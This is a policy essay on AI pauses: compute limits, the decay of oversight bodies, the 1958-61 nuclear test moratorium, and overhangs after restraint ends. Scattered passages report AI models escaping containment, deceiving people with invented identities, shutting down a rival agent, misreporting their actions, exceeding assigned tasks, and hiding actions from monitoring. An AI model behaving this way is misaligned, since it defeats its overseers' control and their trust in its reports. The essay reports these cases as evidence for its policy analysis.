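Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead proposed limiting pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December 2026 that later training can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's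 version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order had told companies to report training runs above that level, so a rule meant for the most powerful future models would have missed many of them three years later. He would rather combine tests of finished models with resident outside auditors and a delay before companies use a new model to build the next one. Such tests track capability more closely than training compute does, but they work only on projects that inspectors already know about.

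### Restricting ideas or restricting chips

If better methods weaken a limit, governments could try to slow the research that produces them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the plan regulates giant data centres but not ideas, so somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to build it once the right approach is known. Such a discovery would suddenly reduce the computing power required, and no estimate of h from past progress would predict it.

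The commenter wanted penalties for spreading advanced AI research, like those that protect nuclear and radar secrets. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, though he was open to the idea if there were enough political will. Another commenter argued that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret method, each government could use it covertly, and the deal would hold only if both were too frightened to try. The first commenter accepted that this would probably still end in disaster, but wanted the delay.

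In *AI 2040*, companies publish their methods, but regulators steer them to improve their models mainly through larger training runs. Where better methods are unavoidable, regulators favour ones that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises. This slows the spread of capability, but one reader of the announcement pointed out that it would also make an unexpected breakthrough more dangerous, because so many chips would already be available to exploit it.

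A third proposal in the same discussion, "Plan A*", resembles Forethought's idea of restricting chips and letting methods improve slowly. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If the restriction left every project with a hundredth of the computing power that superintelligence would take with today's methods, h would have to be about 27 months to gain 15 years and about 54 months to gain 30. Methods would have to improve only a third to a seventh as fast as in the 2024 estimate. This is possible if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, but not if most progress comes from better data and AI systems do the research.

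Carlsmith thinks a government could ban AI research at home fairly well, as governments already do with some dangerous biology and chemistry. He is much less hopeful about checking on a rival's research, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects everywhere much more frightening than monitoring chips. That favours restricting chips first and treating any slowdown in research as a bonus.

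### What the leaders gain

Better methods help the leaders too. Epoch AI argues that if a new method benefits everyone equally, companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power remain just as far behind. The leaders may even benefit more, because some methods work best at scale and because they can run more AI systems to do their research. But during a full halt, they choose to give up this advantage.

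A coalition that had stopped training new models could still use its existing ones for defence, such as finding software flaws or watching for attacks. According to Epoch AI, the amount of work that the world's chips can do for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The coalition could therefore get more work from its models with the same computing power. When a hidden project with a tenth of the coalition's computing power caught up, the coalition could still run about ten times as many copies and would have had a year or two to prepare. This is a good defence against criminals using AI of a known kind, but a poor one against a system that its own makers can't control.

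The coalition could also resume advancing before anyone passed it. If h is 8 months, it could stand still for about 27 months without being overtaken by a hidden project with 10% of its computing power. After that, it would have to advance about as fast as methods improved. This would be slower than today's pace, which also depends on larger training runs. It would be roughly 40% of today's pace if methods improve threefold a year, and 60% if they improve tenfold.

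## Whether oversight bodies keep their force

A limit that has to fall every year needs an institution that will keep lowering it. Inspectors and regulators can lose the will or the means to do so even if nobody repeals a rule or leaves an agreement. This failure is harder to notice than defection because the institution still exists and its staff still go to work.

### How a rule weakens while it stands

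In a 2004 study of American social policy, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described "drift", in which a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for more than 15 years while prices rose by nearly half. Opponents could reduce the wage's real value by blocking every increase, without having to win a vote to cut it. As methods improved, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would drift in the same way.

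Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described other kinds of gradual change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In conversion, officials turn an existing institution to a new purpose. In layering, legislators add new rules that alter the effect of the old ones. James Mahoney and Thelen argued in 2010 that the most likely kind depends on how easily opponents can block a rule change and how much freedom officials have in applying the rules. When opponents can block changes, drift is likely if officials have plenty of freedom, and layering is likely if they have little.

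An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably give each government a veto. The veto would protect the agreement from repeal, but it would also let either government block needed updates. A strict numerical limit would leave inspectors little room for judgment, so a government that disliked the limit would probably press for exemptions.

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, which political scientists call capture. This often starts with a shortage of expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Carlsmith uses as a model for approving AI systems, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing staff misled the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The agency kept its legal powers throughout, but it depended on information from Boeing to decide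 when to use them.

An institution also needs money and people. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that lost a trade dispute could then avoid the ruling by appealing, because the court couldn't hear the appeal.

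Postponing enforcement is slower but can have much the same effect. A 2005 American law required states to issue more secure identity cards by 2008, but officials did not start enforcing it at airports until 2025. They kept postponing because many states were not ready, and enforcing the deadlines would have stopped those states' residents from flying. States also learned from each delay that they could safely wait for the next one.

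### How long international organisations last

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) followed 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
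|---|---|
| A successor with a clearly different role or membership took over | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded away, with no activity for more than ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or became part of one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

About 92% of the organisations lasted the ten years that *AI 2040* needs. The 47 that ended in their first decade amount to a loss of roughly 0.9% a year. About 64 more ended in their second decade, or at least 1.3% a year. That rate is a minimum because some of the youngest organisations had not yet reached twenty. Both rates are far below the 6.5% a year implied by the scenario's estimate for its deal, though that estimate also counts serious impairment.

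Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a feature such as global membership raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending at any given age. Organisations lasted longer if their membership was global rather than regional, and if they had many functions rather than a narrow purpose. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely than others to end, while security organisations were more likely to. An AI inspectorate would do technical work for a security purpose, so it is hard to say which group it would resemble. An inspectorate run by only two countries would fall outside the sample.

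Larger and more important international organisations seem more likely to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only 21 major organisations that had ended since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones. The effect of members leaving is less predictable. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave, but organisations tend to survive the exit of a region's dominant power, which often returns after reforms. An AI agreement might not last long enough for that power to return.

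An oversight body can survive but lose its force. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% (about two in five of those that still existed) were "zombies", which exist in name but do very little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently.

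Some zombie organisations recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and started again in 2012. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones to tell a temporary lull from a real decline. This comparison could be misleading for an AI inspectorate, because inspectors might visit large data centres as often as ever while the dangerous work moved to small ones.

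### Laws and public institutes

The European Union postponed the main duties in its AI Act shortly before they were due to take effect. Companies that supply high-risk AI, for uses such as hiring and credit, were to meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, moved that date to December 2027. It also gave makers of AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028, a year later than their original deadline. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The lack of standards was a real difficulty, but the delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared.

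The same amendment banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. So European legislators loosened one part of the law and tightened another in a single vote. The ban dealt with an obvious harm that few people would defend, while the postponed duties were complicated and expensive for many companies. Rules against losing control of AI look more like the postponed duties until something goes badly wrong. Neither change was about training the most powerful models, so they are better evidence of how legislators treat deadlines than of how they would treat a pause.

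In the United States, a change of government was enough to weaken AI oversight, with no new law needed. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had told companies to report their largest training runs. That June, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on voluntary agreements with companies and on national security risks. Britain didn't need a new law either when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February, with more emphasis on crime and security and none on bias.

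The British institute's new name did not necessarily weaken its work. It was still testing the most advanced models in 2026. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a serious incident in one of its tests, in which AI agents escaped their software enclosure and invented human identities to deceive people. American states also added rules while the federal government removed them. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz) says that a federal bill the company later drafted would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing.

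### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies can change their safety policies faster than governments can change laws. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar exception.

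The critic Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can rewrite it at any time. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August the company had already changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

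When companies promise to keep a safeguard only if their rivals do, one company's lapse can lead the rest to relax theirs. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance per year of relaxing a safeguard for its own reasons. A company with an unconditional promise then has a 90% chance of keeping it for a year. If all five follow whoever relaxes first, the chance falls to 59%. But restraint in a stag hunt is also conditional, since each player does best to cooperate only if the others do. A company may prefer to promise "we will if they will" because it expects to lose the race if it slows down alone, and such a promise could become the basis of a common rule. Someone would have to check that companies are complying, or each would rely on rumours about its rivals.

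Dario Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic needed the flexibility and had made expensive sacrifices for safety. For example, it had its Mythos models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic has also published findings that make it look worse. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese site ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one controlled experiment, its Mythos 5 model had shut down a competing AI agent.

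OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company keeping to its standards to its own disadvantage. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026). The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference. Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Its reports of its actions were not always accurate, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission.

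Rai (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But a developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, which is where many researchers expect loss of control to begin. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is good evidence that a company will give up a launch over a test result, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year.

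Safety policies also depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and said companies weren't being nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wrote that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks anyone determined to get around a rule will find a way.

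### What outside reviewers can see

METR, a nonprofit, tests the most advanced AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. It can't stop a release, so its influence depends on what it can find out and publish. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

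Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions, which counts against the suspicion that METR is simply captured. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, and a reassuring report is weak evidence of low risk if the company would probably have written the same thing even if the risk were higher.

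Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. If a company would report low risk 95% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a report of low risk lowers the reviewer's estimate only to 17%. If direct access to models and staff meant that the reviewer would miss a high risk only 30% of the time, a clean result would lower the estimate to 7%.

The verdict could also go out of date even if it was correct, because a finding that a model is safe because it is weak may not hold for a stronger successor. METR's other reviews suggest how quickly this might happen. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July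 models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Better access has not always led to better public evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors, though METR was free to tell readers about the removal.

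METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic offered a job to one of the assessment's co-authors during the project. The researcher declined, and METR now requires staff who receive such offers to withdraw from the work. Job offers have long been a route to regulatory capture, because a regulator who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it.

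In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. The company also gave up its veto over publication, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). These terms remove some weaknesses of the October review, but access still depends on company policy, so Anthropic could end it.

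OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. The agreements OpenAI signed with METR and three other groups in November were much narrower, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They cover short pilot projects and limit whom the evaluators may talk to. None of them includes testing whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Three former OpenAI safety researchers said the company was going back on Altman's promise.

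Even a limited review can find problems. In an earlier three-week pilot, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found that AI agents could hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary.

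Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks auditing may be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could test. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but an AI evaluator has to use judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from bad. She wants companies to publish much more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop the standards.

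### Steady decay or sudden swings

Oversight seems to have swung back and forth since the start of 2025 rather than steadily declined. Governments and companies mostly loosened their rules until the middle of 2026, with exceptions such as California's law. That summer, OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another got into an Australian health database. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their training, industry leaders called for a slower pace, and companies signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

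International organisations also tend to end in bursts. Only one ended in the first decade of the twentieth century, but eight, or 19% of those in existence, ended in the decade of the First World War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, found that outside shocks were a leading cause of such endings. A shock can therefore destroy an institution as well as revive it. An AI accident might increase support for inspectors, while a war over Taiwan might end inspection.

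Relying on accidents to renew oversight is especially risky during a pause. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of catching a violator, and that chance falls by a fifth each year unless a public incident restores it. With an incident every three years, it never drops below about 31%. After ten years without an incident, it is about 6%. A successful pause would probably mean fewer incidents, so the public could lose interest because the rules were working. And if the next incident were an escaped superintelligence, it might be too late to tighten the rules.

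### Designs that slow decay

Independent funding protects a regulator from only some opponents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, so Congress cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But in February 2025 a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work and declined the next payment, and Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. An AI inspectorate would need protection for its leadership as well as its budget. Several governments could share the appointments, though one of them might refuse to make any, as happened at the World Trade Organization.

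Automatic review has a better record. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires experts to reassess the science at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals they already control, and the decision binds every member without a new treaty. The protocol at first required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, but within five years members had agreed to phase them out almost completely. Companies had found substitutes, which made this much easier than giving up more advanced AI would be. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.

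Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a rule, but they help its opponents if renewal is difficult. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because its supporters couldn't pass it again, so its opponents didn't need to repeal it. International organisations have rarely ended by expiring, though most never had an end date.

An AI agreement would be safer if the stricter rule were the default. The limit on training runs could fall each year by an amount that a joint technical panel calculated, unless both governments agreed to keep it where it was. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade its rival, whereas under an ordinary treaty it could block the update. The panel would still need to know how fast methods were improving, and most of that information belongs to the companies.

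## What happens when restraint ends

An AI agreement may end before researchers finish the safety work it protects. The race would then resume, probably in stages. One government starts to suspect another of cheating and tells its laboratories to prepare to restart, in case the suspicion is right. Its rival notices and makes its own preparations. Eventually one government breaks the agreement openly, and the others follow because none wants to be the last to hold back.

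### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States and the Soviet Union went through most of these stages with nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe this using declassified American documents. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Talks on a permanent ban would begin on 31 October. All three governments hurried through more tests in September and October.

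They signed no treaty, and no inspectors checked compliance. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did.

The talks stalled over inspection. American officials usually wanted about 20 visits a year to check whether tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or bombs, while Soviet officials would accept about three. New American data also suggested that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were wrong, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The two sides were close to a partial deal in spring 1960 until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

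American and Soviet military leaders kept pressing to resume nuclear testing. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare a large series of tests. On 31 August, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It exploded the first bomb the next day, after 34 months of restraint, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

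The United States was less ready. It resumed testing within about two weeks, but at a site in Nevada that could handle only small explosions, mostly underground. *Operation Nougat*, an encyclopedia entry on this series, lists 44 tests, the largest of 67 kilotons. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, almost 750 times as powerful. The United States did not resume large atmospheric tests until April 1962.

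The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 nuclear tests in the sixteen months after their testing moratorium ended, or at least 12 a month. Together with Britain, they had averaged about three atmospheric tests a month from 1953 to 1958. Weapons laboratories had kept designing bombs during the moratorium and had a backlog of designs to test, though the Berlin crisis was also a reason to hurry.

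The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then made both governments keener on a treaty. They still could not agree on inspections, so the treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests for good but made underground tests routine. This narrower agreement lasted where the moratorium had failed, but an AI race might not allow a second attempt, because sixteen months of racing could be decisive.

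### Staying ready to restart

Because the Soviet Union had broken the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, American generals would support the 1963 test ban treaty only if the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The country maintained that readiness for years but never resumed those tests.

An example with invented numbers shows why AI rivals would also want to stay ready to restart. Suppose a country that has kept its teams and plans together can restart in one month, while an unprepared one needs four. After restarting, a violator needs six more months to gain a decisive lead. The other side notices three months after the violator begins, and then has to restart its own programme. The table shows how much time the other side has to spare.

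| | Other side unprepared | Other side prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Violator unprepared | 3 months | 6 months |
| Violator prepared | None | 3 months |

Each side is safer if it prepares to restart, whatever the other does. But if both prepare, they have three months to spare, the same as if neither had prepared. A breach also becomes decisive after seven months instead of ten, so diplomats have less time to settle a false alarm. Preparation lets leaders restart with a single order, which is most tempting if they think the other side is unprepared. And if everyone is allowed to prepare, inspectors can no longer treat preparations as a warning.

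The time available to detect cheating also shrinks as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. After a year of pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, though the visible gap would be unchanged. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough when the pause begins, but too slow after a year.

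In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the monitoring it needs after about 19 months. If restarting takes two months instead of being immediate, that point comes after about 11 months. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they show how much a government could gain from being ready. Near-equal rivals would have even less time, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

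Being ready to restart deters a violator only if the other side would actually do it. Gan also considers the much higher risks in an AI Futures Project scenario, where a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable.

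*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes limits on how quickly anyone could restart. They are modeled on the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The remotely disabled chips in *AI 2040* serve the same purpose. Such limits give both sides more time after a breach, as long as neither can secretly remove them.

### The overhang

A sudden restart would be more dangerous if an overhang, or unused capacity, had built up during restraint, because developers could immediately build something much larger than before. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for three years while the computing power available to developers grows 2.5-fold a year. When the freeze ends, the largest possible run would be about 16 times (2.5³) as large as at the start.

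The jump depends on chip production. The table assumes that the largest possible run grows in proportion to the stock of chips and that no chips wear out.

| What governments freeze for three years | Growth in the largest possible run |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 16-fold |
| Training runs, and the yearly output of chip factories | Nearly 4-fold |
| Training runs, and the total number of chips | None |

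Even a 16-fold jump would only bring developers to the size of training run they could have reached without a pause. The danger is that they would skip the models in between and lose the chance to find problems while the systems were still weak. Better methods developed during the pause would make the jump larger.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a limit on computing power. First, the limit has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it. Second, progress has to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A limit might end suddenly because it expired, a court overturned it or a foreign breakthrough frightened the government. Full catch-up is less likely, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

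Governments could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually, but this would take years. If they let the largest run in the example grow fourfold a year, about the recent pace, developers would need almost six years to use up the overhang, because chips would keep accumulating meanwhile. At tenfold a year, they would need about two. But if the agreement collapsed in a quarrel, nobody would enforce the schedule.

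### Whether a pause would backfire

Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* includes the overhang in a broader argument against a pause. It argues that alignment researchers need to test their ideas on advanced models, and that a pause would leave them with old ones. Belrose argues that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study, and much of their theory turned out to be useless or misleading. This objection is weaker now than in 2023, since a pause today would leave researchers with far better models than GPT-4.

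Belrose also expected that a realistic pause would not restrict hardware. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. (The earlier example reached a 16-fold increase in three years because it also counted purchases of more chips.) The pause would not cover every country either, and once countries outside it started to catch up, participating governments would be less likely to end it gradually.

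Critics replied that Belrose had argued against a temporary pause by some countries, whereas advocates wanted a stopgap on the way to international rules. *We're not ready* describes an ideal pause that would also stop people building more AI hardware, though its author was less sure that a partial pause would help. Governments may still be most likely to adopt a partial pause, so critics can't dismiss Belrose's objection just because advocates want a different kind.

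*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes how large the jump would be. If companies stopped training larger models, they would buy fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less, and fewer people would enter the field, all of which would take time to rebuild. Developers would lose time for alignment work only if they used up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take two years with or without a pause, they would lose no time for that work.

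One commenter calculated that three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would make hardware 64 times better during a three-year pause. Equal progress in methods and a doubling of budgets every year would bring the total increase to about 32,000-fold. The essay's author answered that chipmakers plan around what they expect to sell. The commenter pointed out that chipmakers also sell chips for video games and for running existing models. Another reader thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

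A pause that limits only training is easier to accept than one that also shuts down AI services, but it would leave a larger overhang. Companies could keep selling their existing models and buying chips to run them, and those chips could be used for training once the pause ended. Shutting down AI services as well would remove much of the demand for chips.

Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that faster progress after a pause isn't always more dangerous. Gan's model covers an 18-month period that ends with AI better than the top experts at nearly everything. Some of the danger comes from each month that people use a risky AI system, and some from each step to a stronger one. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers resume with more chips and spend less time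 at each later level. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the system people go on using during the pause is more dangerous by then. The result for early pauses assumes that steps are no riskier when developers take them quickly. Otherwise, an early pause could raise the risk too.

### Looking for overhangs in history

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where steady growth paused because of an outside cause and then rapidly returned to the old trend. The author found no good example.

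Land speed records came closest to returning to their old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put them in cars, they raised the record very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again just short of the old trend.

Bans that governments later lifted show even less sign of an overhang. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that producers had suddenly become much more efficient. Supporters of nuclear power hope lighter rules would make reactors ten times cheaper to build, whereas a full return to the 1960s trend would make them about a million times cheaper. The author suggests that temporary rules often survive in some form, investors and skilled workers leave, and suppliers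 lose an important customer.

This is good evidence that full catch-up is unusual, but weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies had both a sudden end to restrictions and a main input that kept improving for other reasons. A commenter on the AI Impacts post expected computing power to keep getting cheaper whether or not governments paused AI.

The interwar naval treaties look like a closer match. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep new ones below 35,000 tons. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt for the three largest navies. Italy understated the weight of some of its ships, and others exploited loopholes. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937,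 the first day it could. That November, Japan began the *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons.

A reader of the AI Impacts search argued that this was an overhang. Total American naval tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and improvements in aircraft since the 1920s had made carriers far more useful. The researcher who ran the search then checked records covering a longer period and found a possible overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger later persuaded the researcher not to trust the data, which mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in some years seemed wrong by a factor of ten.

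The dates are also evidence against an overhang. Congress ordered the largest expansion in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France and more than three years after the limits ended. The United States would probably have built a huge fleet for the war even if there had been no treaties. The two British battleships suggest instead that governments prepare to restart before an agreement ends.

### The race before and after

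A race that resumes after a failed pause would differ from the one that governments had tried to avoid.

| | What could make the later race safer | What could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Investors and researchers have left | Companies that were behind have caught up with the limit |
| Size of the lead | Inspectors have kept secret projects small | The same lead gives less time to respond |
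| Trust | Each side knows the other's data centres and officials | One side has just broken its word |
| Public attention | Voters understand the danger | Voters think the warnings were exaggerated |
| Safety knowledge | Researchers have used the time well | Researchers lacked good models or money |

A country that pauses alone can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. If it pauses too early, it may have no lead left when AI does become dangerous.

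Failed restraint can also leave behind work that later negotiators can use. The 1963 test ban was close to one Eisenhower had proposed in 1959, so diplomats did not have to start over after the testing moratorium collapsed. But when restraint ends in a secret breach, each side may stop believing the other's inspection reports, and a second agreement would need stricter checks than the first.

Safety knowledge probably matters most. Carlsmith argues that extra time is valuable even if AIs do most of the alignment research, because they too can achieve more in three years than in three months. In the earlier example, the AI risk starts at 30% and each year of research removes 15% of what remains, so after three years the risk is about 18%. If the pause then collapses and the rush makes development 1.5 times as dangerous, the risk is 28%, still slightly better than with no pause. If the rush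 makes it twice as dangerous, the risk is 37% and the pause has done harm. The pause breaks even if the rush raises the risk by about 63%.

If nobody uses the pause for research, any extra danger from the rush leaves the world worse off. A longer pause allows more research but can create a much larger overhang. After ten years, the risk in this example would be about 6%, so the world would still benefit unless the rush made development more than five times as dangerous. With 2.5-fold growth a year, however, the largest possible training run would by then be about 9,500 times larger than at the start. The failure of a long pause would therefore be much less dangerous if the pause had limited chips as well as training.

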